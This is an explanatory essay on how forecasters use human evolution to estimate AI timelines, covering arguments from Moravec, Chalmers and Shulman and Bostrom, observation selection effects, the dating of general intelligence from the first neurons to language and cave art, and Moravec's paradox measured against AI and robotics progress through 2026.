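# Human evolution as a reference point for AI timelines, and the correction for observation selection effects

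## The argument from human evolution to AI forecasts

Human evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across almost any domain, without an earlier example to copy. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) therefore use it as a reference point. They infer how hard general intelligence will be to engineer from when it appeared, how long the abilities behind it took to evolve, and how much computation animal nervous systems performed along the way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, describe this as a common argument that AI with general intelligence is feasible.

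Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, uses natural evolution as a guide to where AI research money should go, and acknowledges reasoning from a sample of one. That sample is also not random. The people who study Earth's record exist because evolution succeeded in producing intelligence here, and they would have a success to study even if evolution fails almost everywhere else. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only make observations from places that have observers.

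### What the forecasts measure

Many forecasts that draw on evolution try to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term this way for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how large a change it describes. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

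Evolution produced general intelligence, which is a different target from AI that transforms the world. Forecasters usually connect the two by assuming that a machine with general intelligence would be enough to transform the world. But general intelligence may not be necessary. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on forecasting from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives very powerful research tools as an example of AI that could be transformative while falling short of human-level general intelligence.

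Brains and computers can be compared by how much arithmetic they do. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the total number of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, completes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total and the rate are easy to confuse, partly because older papers write "FLOPS" for the rate and partly because the field uses "compute" loosely for any computing resource. Training computation is the total FLOP that developers use to adjust a model's internal parameters to make it capable. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^28 FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^25 FLOP.

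### Moravec's birds and Chalmers's two premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and intelligent animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. The comparison relied on the general claim that if something has evolved, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult.

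Moravec reasoned that evolution and engineering are both searches under limited resources. When a search must find the best arrangement of many components at once, the number of possibilities to examine grows exponentially with the number of components. Building in stages takes far less effort, because the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and roughly linearly with the number of stages. Evolution built in stages, from atoms to amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals, and engineers can do the same. The argument assumes that evolution never had to make an enormous leap in a single stage. That looks safe for a single planet, but evolution might make such a leap by chance on a few planets out of a vast number.

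Moravec also used flight to make a claim about timing. He argued that early aircraft failed because their engines had too little power for their weight, and that AI was failing because computers were up to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the tasks those systems are specially wired for. He thought the gap could close in ten years and that human equivalence might arrive in the following decade, but it did not. The Center on Long-Term Risk later checked the history of engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. The Center considers this weak evidence about AI because it is one case and nobody has surveyed other inventions that have a biological counterpart.

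*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short memo from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, is an early dissent, written in response to a paper in which Moravec made much the same case. According to the memo, there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, but existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. The memo also objects to arguing for neural networks because animals have them, since engineers can use some designs that evolution cannot. Birds, for example, show that flight is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about the easiest way to achieve it.

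In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, humans can produce AI before long. The second premise rests on the fact that evolution works without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to go much faster. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. This conclusion is compatible with almost any current forecast, so forecasters need other evidence to arrive at a date.

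Chalmers listed possible objections to the argument, including that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes evolution needed extraordinary luck must reject the premise about what evolution did. He thought that premise remained plausible. But the added words turn it from a historical fact into a claim about probability, which the historical fact alone does not establish.

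### The two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took up this gap. They separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution as a general sign that the problem is tractable by whatever method engineers choose:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
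3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably achieve it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last. The step from evolution to engineers needs more care, because accepting it requires some confidence in human ingenuity, and the evidence for that confidence has to come from outside evolutionary history. A forecaster who thinks engineers can solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need the argument, since they would then succeed however hard intelligence was to evolve. The argument is useful only to a forecaster who thinks engineers are about as good as blind search, or moderately better.

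Brains are intricate, efficient and poorly understood, but this alone does not show that engineers face a very hard problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that evolution would have made brains intricate in any case. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy and hinder movement, and a longer childhood would give an animal more chances to be eaten, so selection favours intricate, efficient brains even where a crude, oversized one would think just as well. Engineers can build the oversized design instead. A critic can still argue that some particular property of brains is both necessary for transformative AI and out of reach for a long time.

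The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions, scores each with a fitness function, keeps and varies the best, and repeats. The argument runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was non-hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for evolutionary algorithms to recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimization that natural selection performed in our ancestry.

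The conclusion is that engineers will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in software. This version of the argument doesn't depend on optimism about human insight, since the machine repeats the search, but it does require an estimate of the computation involved. Shulman and Bostrom attempted one and judged that a straightforward simulation of the nervous systems in evolutionary history would stay far out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend of falling computing costs. Engineers could use far less computation by selecting for intelligence alone, whereas much of natural selection involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, and Shulman and Bostrom allowed that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Past results from evolutionary algorithms give little guidance,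 because the algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning by the time Hannun reviewed them in 2021.

Both arguments have the same second premise, that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Without it, the argument from problem difficulty gives no reason to think that engineers could build such intelligence without extreme difficulty. The argument from evolutionary algorithms also fails, since a programmer might have to simulate evolution on a huge number of planets before one run succeeded.

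### Why success on Earth does not settle the matter

One could support the premise by pointing out that evolution succeeded in producing human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom test this argument with two scenarios. In the first, which they call Non-hard Intelligence, simple and discoverable algorithms for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path exists, and evolution needs such extraordinary luck that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

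Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of one half on each scenario. In both scenarios, every civilization that examines its own past finds that evolution produced its ancestors, though there are far fewer civilizations in the hard scenario. The observation has a probability of 1 either way, so the odds stay at one to one. The odds would change if an outside party picked a planet with life at random and reported that intelligence had evolved there. That report would be likely in the easy scenario but would have a probability of 10^-1000 in the hard one, so the forecaster would become almost certain of the easy scenario.

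The hard scenario needs a very large universe. With a success rate of 1 in 10^1000, there must be about 10^1000 living planets before we should expect even one civilization, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. The scenario is not absurd, because some cosmological theories describe a universe that is infinite or large enough. The rate is also an extreme chosen for clarity, and the same reasoning applies if it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

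Philosophers disagree about whether this treatment of the evidence is right. It follows the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from the actual observers in some chosen group. Under the rival Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which strongly favours the easy scenario. Even under SSA, the selection effect undermines only evidence that observers were bound to find in either scenario. Observers need not find that intelligence arose at a particular point in their planet's lifetime, or that clever animals evolved on distant branches of the evolutionary tree, so such facts can still help distinguish the scenarios.

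### Possibility, difficulty and upper bounds

Writers put the evolutionary record to three uses that are easy to confuse, and the selection effect bears on each differently.

Human evolution shows that physical processes can produce general intelligence. One success is enough to prove this, whether it was typical or a fluke, but it doesn't show how long AI will take to develop. Moravec moved from this possibility to confidence that AI would take about as long as other technological achievements, a step that requires evidence about how difficult intelligence is to produce.

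The argument uses the evolutionary record to estimate how much search it takes to find a design that works. The selection effect applies in full to this estimate, because observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet whether it was nearly inevitable or a one-in-a-billion accident. Elapsed time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and a long delay may reflect a lack of selection for it.

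The remaining use of human evolution is as an upper bound on the computation needed. If a certain amount was enough for blind evolution, engineers who search at least as well should need no more. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors framework includes such an estimate, the evolution anchor, which sets the computation needed for transformative AI equal to that done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. The framework as a whole estimates when developers could get transformative AI by training one very large model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this as a "soft upper bound" on the date, because other routes may well be quicker than such a brute-force one.

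An upper bound of this kind can be too low. Evolution's total computation was enough on Earth, but if only one comparable planet in a thousand produces general intelligence, someone repeating the process blindly should expect to need about a thousand runs, which adds three orders of magnitude. The bound also leaves out the computation needed to provide an environment. Evolution already had a physically realistic world, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, while a programmer has to simulate one or find a substitute that takes less computation. Nor does the bound establish the least computation that would be enough, which could be many orders of magnitude lower.

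### The order of work

To get from the record to a forecast, a forecaster has to make several choices, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Decide what counts as general intelligence and date its emergence, which fixes the stretch of evolution that matters.
2. Work out how long each of the relevant abilities took to evolve, and what that time can reveal about difficulty.
3. Estimate the computation that evolution used, in total FLOP.
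4. Choose a theory of observation selection effects, or divide confidence among several, before making any correction, since SSA and SIA can draw opposite lessons from the same facts.
5. Model the timing of the evolutionary steps, to learn how many improbable ones the record allows and how improbable they might have been.
6. Correct the computation estimate for the luck that may be hidden in it.
7. Put the corrected figure back into the full forecast and measure how far the date moves, which depends on how much weight the forecast gave to evolution to begin with.

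## Dating the emergence of general intelligence

General intelligence evolved over time, so a forecaster has to decide which stretch of time to count. The start depends on what the forecaster takes as given, such as a simple nervous system or the brain of an ape. The end is when our ancestors had full general intelligence. The interval can range from about a hundred thousand years to most of a billion years, depending on these two choices.

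Researchers can date the emergence of general intelligence only indirectly. They date evidence such as the split between two lineages, a skull or an engraved piece of ochre, and infer the ability from it.

### Fossils, molecular clocks and artefacts

A fossil gives a minimum age for the branch it belongs to. A 4.4-million-year-old skull from the human branch shows that the branch existed by then. The branch is probably older, because a new lineage takes time to develop recognisable features and because few species leave fossils. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 7% of primate species are in the fossil record.

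A molecular clock uses DNA differences between two groups to estimate when they separated. If they differ at a fraction *d* of the sites compared, and each lineage changes at a rate *r* per site per year, they separated about *d*/(2*r*) years ago. The 2 accounts for changes in both lineages. With *d* = 0.012 and *r* = 10^-9, the estimate is 6 million years. With a rate one quarter lower, it is 8 million. The rate is hard to determine because it varies with the time between generations, and researchers often have to set it using fossils, which give only minimum ages.

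An artefact gives the latest possible date by which the ability to make it had emerged. The maker's ancestors may have had the same ability but never used it, used it on wood that rotted, or left tools that nobody has found. Until 2015, the oldest known flaked stone tools were 2.6 million years old. Archaeologists then reported tools from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, which *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates to about 3.3 million years ago, some 700,000 years earlier.

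### From the first neurons to the chimpanzee split

Nerve cells are soft and almost never fossilize, so researchers date the first neurons using molecular clocks and by comparing which living animals have them. Estimates are commonly between about 600 and 800 million years ago. Biologists also disagree about whether neurons evolved only once or evolved separately in comb jellies and other animals. Forecasters often round the time since the first neurons up to a billion years. That is probably a few hundred million years too long, but the error is less than a factor of two.

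Based on early animal fossils, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Molecular clocks tend to give older dates. The animal was probably small and worm-like, with a simple nervous system, so the large brains of octopuses and mammals evolved almost entirely independently. A forecaster estimating how readily evolution turns simple nervous systems into clever animals can use this ancestor as a starting point.

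The conventional date for the split between humans and chimpanzees is about 6 million years ago, but recent studies disagree about whether that is right. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. d'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues collected 202 published molecular estimates, which range from 1.3 to 14 million years. They pooled the genome-based ones, leaving out any younger than 4.4 million years because widely accepted fossils from the human branch are that old. The pooled estimate is 8.0 million years, with a 95% interval from 7.28 to 8.69 million.

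*Sahelanthropus*, a fossil ape from Chad that is between 7.1 and 7.3 million years old, supports the older date. If it belonged to either the human or the chimpanzee branch, the split must be older than the fossil, though specialists dispute where it belongs. Some molecular dates also seem to merely repeat their own assumptions. Many studies impose a minimum age near 6 million years, and more than twice as many estimates fall between 6.25 and 6.5 million as a normal distribution would predict. Pooling the estimates also biases the result towards younger dates, because studies with younger estimates tend to report smaller errors and so receive more weight.

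This dispute matters little for AI forecasting, because moving from 6 to 8 million years lengthens the span by a third, or about an eighth of an order of magnitude. The 6-million-year figure is an adequate approximation for the arithmetic.

### Stone tools and larger brains

Sites as old as Lomekwi 3 are so rare that the first flaked tools were almost certainly older. Key used the spacing of the known early sites to estimate that flaked tools originated 3.89 million years ago, but warns that this figure is more precise than the dating of the sites allows. Tool use itself would have begun even earlier. Chimpanzees use tools, so the earliest hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the chimpanzee split) probably did too, and they may have cut with naturally sharp stones or broken bone long before anyone made a flake on purpose.

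Stone tools are also poor evidence of which species made them. Up to 15 hominin species overlap in time with the Oldowan, the first well-defined style of stone tool, and its oldest known site contains teeth of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch. According to *On the Evolving Biology of Language*, the hominin living near Lomekwi had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, similar in size to a chimpanzee's. Stone tools therefore show that an animal with an ape-sized brain had skilled hands and could plan to some extent, but these abilities fall well short of general intelligence.

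Skulls are more direct evidence because they record the brain's size and some of its shape. *Homo erectus*, which appeared around 2 million years ago, had a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres. Key reports that more human-like frontal lobes appeared only after 1.7 million years ago, and that features like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 780,000 to 130,000 years ago. Brains grew within species as well as from one species to the next, so the fossils show a long trend with no obvious threshold. However, volume is only a proxy for ability, and a few late hominins still had small brains.

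### When *Homo sapiens* began

Forecasters who date general intelligence from the origin of our species usually place it about 300,000 years ago. The earliest fossils that mix archaic and modern features date from about 300,000 to 190,000 years ago and come from northern, eastern and southern Africa. A skull from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia with modern features is about 230,000 years old.

Genetics gives a similar date for a different event, the deepest division among *Homo sapiens* populations. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. Those who lived more than about 1,400 years ago show no sign of the later mixing with other groups that obscures older splits in the DNA of living people. Comparing the ancient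 DNA with that of other groups dates the deepest division to around 300,000 years ago, although the figure depends on the assumed mutation rate and generation time.

Further back, the species has no clear starting point. In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) use a statistical model of modern genomes to infer that everyone alive descends from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, in a ratio of roughly 80 to 20. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* describes fossils about 773,000 years old that may lie close to the base of our lineage, and cites genetic evidence that our last common ancestor with Neanderthals lived between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. "The origin of *Homo sapiens*" could mean the separation from Neanderthals, the mixing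 of the two populations or the first modern skeletons, and the oldest of these dates is about three times the youngest.

### Sudden or gradual language

Language is the ability many researchers connect most closely with general intelligence, and its date is the most disputed. Researchers disagree about whether language came in a single step or in many, and about when people had it. These two questions are often confused, but they are separate, since a single step could have happened early and a gradual process could have finished late.

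The best-known account of a sudden origin comes from the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky. They hold that syntax depends on one operation, called Merge, which joins two items into a unit and can then join that unit to something else, without limit. They see no useful partial version of Merge, so one mutation might have been enough to introduce it. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters date the origin of Merge to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000.

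The best evidence that general intelligence emerged recently is the pace of invention. According to *The mystery of language evolution*, technology improved only occasionally for more than 2 million years, and the continual innovation typical of living people appeared very recently. Complex stone tools and the control of fire, according to the same paper, don't require a modern mind. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, give a theoretical reason to expect a jump, though their model doesn't date it. A symbolic code is useless without something able to interpret it, so the two have to emerge together, and a population that has only part of the system may never get the rest.

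Every human population has language, which is evidence against a late date. If the capacity had appeared after populations separated, some living groups should lack it or have something noticeably different, but none do. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, use this to set a latest possible date. They took 15 genetic studies of when the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everyone else. The median estimates put the division at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000, so the capacity for language must be at least that old.

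Miyagawa and colleagues' argument is stronger than their date for the population split. Jakobsson and colleagues put the same split at around 300,000 years ago, a date that Miyagawa and colleagues dismiss as implausible when it appears in earlier work. The ancient genomes are the stronger evidence, since later mixing between populations can make an old split look recent. If the split happened 300,000 years ago, the same argument implies that the capacity for language is at least that old, which is earlier than any date supporters of Merge propose. The argument assumes that the capacity did not spread between populations after they split. Jakobsson and colleagues found no sign of genes flowing into southernmost Africa until about 1,400 years ago, so a late arrival of the capacity from the north looks unlikely, although genes did flow the other way.

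A defender of the sudden account can reply that Merge appeared early, as a tool of private thought, and that people began using it in speech much later. Merge could then still have arisen in a single step, but the mental ability, which is what forecasters want to date, would be older than the sudden account claims.

Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue for an earlier date. They draw on genetics, fossils, archaeology and linguistics to argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would put its origin at least half a million years ago, in the ancestor they shared with us. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, add genetic evidence. They examined stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the chimpanzee split and before the Neanderthal split about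 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome. In a sample of 350 children, genetic variants elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7% of the variation in how well the children repeated sentences, and adding the variants in these stretches raised the figure to 7.7%. The added variants had no clear link to nonverbal intelligence. In samples totalling more than 100,000 people, variants in these stretches were also linked to verbal abilities, though some effects were very small.

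This is good evidence that DNA which changed before the Neanderthal split affects language today. It is weaker evidence that language existed then. We can't work out when eyes evolved from genes that make one person's eyesight better than another's, and the DNA changes may have served some other purpose before they affected language.

Experiments with stone tools also support an early, gradual origin. Key describes studies in which people learned toolmaking better from teachers who could talk. Key also describes brain scans in which making Acheulean hand-axes, which first appeared about 1.8 million years ago, engaged regions associated with language. But the volunteers had modern brains, and may have used language for a task that *Homo erectus* managed without it.

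On balance, the idea that one mutation around 80,000 years ago created the modern mind is hard to maintain. It has little genetic support, because Jakobsson and colleagues found that many protein variants once thought universal in modern humans are not. One of these variants had seemed a promising explanation for our larger frontal lobes, but the older version of the gene has a frequency of 27% in seven ancient southern African genomes. The researchers suggest that many different combinations of variants can produce a modern human. An earlier jump and a long build-up both remain possible. The later test of the path from animal brains to human intelligence covers whether either one needed unusual luck.

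### Art, and the delay between capacity and culture

Symbolic objects are the last of the candidates and the easiest to recognise. In January 2026 Griffith University announced that a hand stencil in a cave on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia, is at least 67,800 years old. Archaeology's *Mark of the Human* (2026) describes how the researchers used the steady decay of uranium into thorium to date the mineral crust that had grown over the pigment. The crust formed after someone made the stencil, so the art could be much older.

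Better methods can move such dates without a new discovery. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* re-dated a hunting scene from at least 43,900 years to about 50,200 by sampling its crust more finely. Early art also may not be the work of our species. Hyperallergic's *This Handprint May Be the World's Oldest Rock Art* notes that the previous oldest known rock art, from Spain and about 66,000 years old, is thought to be Neanderthal.

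Symbolic behaviour is older than cave painting. People in southern Africa were engraving patterns on ochre by about 77,000 years ago, and Miyagawa and colleagues estimate that such behaviour became routine around 100,000 years ago. An older theory tied language to a burst of art about 40,000 years ago. *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that the evidence for this burst comes mainly from Europe, while people had already spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago.

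People with modern skeletons, and probably with language, lived for well over 100,000 years before symbolic objects became common. Archaeologists call this the sapient paradox. One explanation is that the brain changed again without leaving a mark on the skeleton. Another is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds to it. Such growth starts slowly even if brains don't change.

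A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a population starts with one technique 300,000 years ago and doubles its stock every 20,000 years. After 15 doublings, it has 32,768 techniques today, but 100,000 years ago it had 1,024, or about 3% of that total. An archaeologist would see nearly all the techniques appear in the last third of the period and might infer a recent change in the brain, although the example assumes none. Real populations also lose techniques when groups shrink or lose contact, which would make the early record look even emptier.

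Evidence of learning goes back much further than the art. Key cites an analysis of stone tools which found that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) work out what kind of teaching or imitation people would have needed to pass on each of 103 Palaeolithic cultural traits, and trace how those methods changed over 3.3 million years. This is a better guide to mental ability than the number of objects, because it is based on what learners had to be able to do.

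Capacity and culture affected each other, though. Better tools gave hominins richer food, which could support larger brains, and hominins with larger brains could invent better tools. Key also describes how toolmaking training changed the brain structure of modern volunteers, so part of what looks like inherited capacity may be learned.

This distinction affects which years a forecast should include. If the capacity was complete 300,000 years ago, the time since then measures how long people took to accumulate knowledge, and a forecaster who ends the count at cave art or farming is adding cultural time to an estimate of biological evolution. AI developers do not have to wait for that knowledge to accumulate, because they can train a model on what people have already written down.

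### How much the choice matters

The start date makes far more difference than any dispute about the end date. A billion years is about 170 times the 6 million years since the chimpanzee split (2.2 orders of magnitude) and over 3,000 times the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* (3.5 orders of magnitude). The gaps in computation will differ from these, since the number and size of brains also changed.

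The end date matters only when the start is recent. One forecaster might end the count 600,000 years ago, with early cumulative culture, and another 67,800 years ago, with the Sulawesi stencil. Their totals would differ by about 0.1% if they counted from the ancestor humans share with octopuses, and by about 10% if they counted from the split with chimpanzees. For a forecaster who starts with *Homo sapiens*, the end date almost entirely determines the total, which is 165,000 years if language marks the end at 135,000 years ago and zero if the species had the full capacity from the beginning.

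Researchers studying the whole history of life can therefore ignore the argument about language. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) date intelligence to roughly the present because their model covers more than 4 billion years.

| Start of the count | Date | Main evidence | Forecasting question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
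| First neurons | Roughly 600–800 million years ago, often rounded up to a billion | Molecular clocks, comparison of living animals | What would it take to evolve general intelligence from the simplest nervous systems? |
| Human–octopus ancestor | At least 560 million years ago | Fossils, molecular clocks | How readily do simple nervous systems lead to complex ones on separate branches? |
| Human–chimpanzee split | About 6 million years ago, possibly 8 million or more | Molecular clocks, fossils | If AI had the abilities of an ape, how far would it be from human ones? |
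| First flaked stone tools | By 3.3 million years ago, perhaps 3.9 million | Artefacts | How far is it from skilled tool use to general intelligence? |
| Larger brains in *Homo* | From about 2 million years ago | Fossil skulls | How much can come from enlarging and adjusting a design that already works? |
| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years ago | Fossils, genomes | How much changed after the modern human body plan was in place? |
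| Language | By 135,000 or 300,000 years ago, perhaps over 500,000 | Genomes, inference from living populations | Once a system has language, how quickly do other abilities follow? |
| Symbolic art | By 67,800 years ago for cave art, earlier for engravings | Artefacts | How long after the capacity exists do its results become visible? |

The usual mistake is to use the span from one row to answer the question in another. Six million years may be a fair measure of the distance from ape to human, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of producing an ape, which took evolution about a hundred times as long. A forecaster who uses the short span has to show that AI already has an ape's abilities. This is hard to show because AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Language models learned to write before robots could move around a forest as well as a chimpanzee. The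 long span avoids this assumption, but it includes hundreds of millions of years in which selection acted mostly on traits other than intelligence.

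## Reading difficulty from how long each ability took to evolve

Once a forecaster has dated the abilities, they can treat the time each took to evolve as a measure of difficulty. By this measure, an ability that took evolution 500 million years is much harder to build than one that took 5 million. Two well-known arguments use time this way. One compares perception and movement with abstract reasoning, and the other starts from the short interval between apes and humans.

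### Old skills and new ones

The comparison between perception and reasoning came from a surprise in early AI research. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and play draughts well. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the best programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) concluded that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting.

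Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection organised large parts of the brain to do those tasks efficiently. The kind of rational thought people use in chess may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly. Moravec judged that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Researchers now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

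The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew the same conclusion more directly from the evolutionary timeline in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). Evolution took most of its time to produce animals that could sense and move in a changing world, while language, problem solving and expert knowledge came very late. Brooks inferred that these later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones are in place, and recommended starting with robots that had the skills of insects.

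This reasoning combines two claims. The first is that a long interval means a long search, so any working design is hard to find. The second is that a long interval gives selection time to refine a design, so human performance is hard to match. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) makes the second claim. It estimates that evolution has optimized hundreds of millions of decisions in the brain's design, and notes that crude machines such as calculators and bulldozers easily beat us at tasks for which evolution did not optimize us. If only the second claim is true, the age of a skill indicates how good humans are at it, but a much worse version might still be useful and easy to build.

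### The record to late 2026

AI has broadly developed in the order that Moravec and Brooks would lead us to expect. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI has since moved on to research-level mathematics. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, measures the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, that length doubled about every seven months for more than five years, from around 3 seconds to around 2 hours by August 2025. It has grown further since.

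Robots have progressed less evenly. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (February 2026) found that companies were already using autonomous robots to deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Robots could also pick varied items from warehouse shelves with over 99% reliability. But most assembly and household tasks remained in the laboratory, and no robot had come close to assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture. Few demonstrations showed that a robot could transfer its skill to new objects or places. In one uncut, hour-long demonstration, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages on a conveyor belt with about 95% accuracy but took roughly four times as long as an average worker.

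General-purpose language models can also control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several of them on a range of robot bodies. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, though newer ones tended to do better. There is no common scale for comparing this result with a gold-medal score in mathematics, even though it looks worse.

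A score on such a test also depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. When the models had to write the program that moved a humanoid's joints, none could make it stand up from a collapsed position. When they moved a robot arm directly, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks. They did much better when a separate network trained on movement turned their instructions into coordinated motion. Such networks are widely available for four-legged robots, so a language model's failure to balance a robot is poor evidence that balance is hard to engineer. It mainly shows that the model's other abilities don't carry over to balancing.

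Speed is another obstacle. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while language models produce fewer than one. They paused the simulation between commands to remove this handicap. *Robot-Use Agents* lists this delay as a current limitation of language models that operate robots, and predicts that engineers will overcome it.

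The gap between mathematics and robotics has explanations that don't involve evolution. Developers can train models on enormous amounts of text, and computers can check many proofs and programs automatically. Robot training data is scarcer because people often have to produce it by operating a robot by hand. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got its robots to do both using only cameras, by training on more demonstrations. Rivière and Denain put the company's average reliability on the challenges at about 52%, so the tasks are not solved, but a lack of data seems to have been a larger obstacle than the designer thought.

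In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox empirically and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. If they leave those out, the remaining tasks will tend to be ones where people and machines differ, even if how hard a task is for people has no general relationship to how hard it is for machines.

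In several cases, the age of abilities also fails to predict the order in which machines acquired them. Image classifiers matched people on a standard test of recognising photographed objects in 2015, years before programs could write a coherent essay, although vision is far older than language. In robotics, navigation has reached the market ahead of most skilled handling of objects, although animals navigated long before any of them had hands.

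Moravec's forecasts had mixed success. He expected reasoning programs to be "quite superhuman" around 2031, which now looks cautious for mathematics. He also expected robots with the abilities of a reptile to be cooking gourmet meals and cleaning bathrooms between 2000 and 2010. Most importantly, he thought the fastest way to reach common sense was to build robots that gained abilities in roughly the order that animals did. Language models instead learned a great deal about everyday life from text, and AI reached research-level mathematics without first learning to move like an animal.

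A defender of Brooks could reply, plausibly, that the models benefited from the results of perception and movement because people with bodies wrote their training text. But if engineers can reuse the results of an early stage, the time evolution spent on it no longer determines how long engineers will need.

### The short interval between apes and humans

The other argument is that our ancestors went from roughly the abilities of an ape to those of a modern human in about 6 million years, around 1% of the time since the first neurons. This suggests that general intelligence needed no large new mechanism beyond what apes already had.

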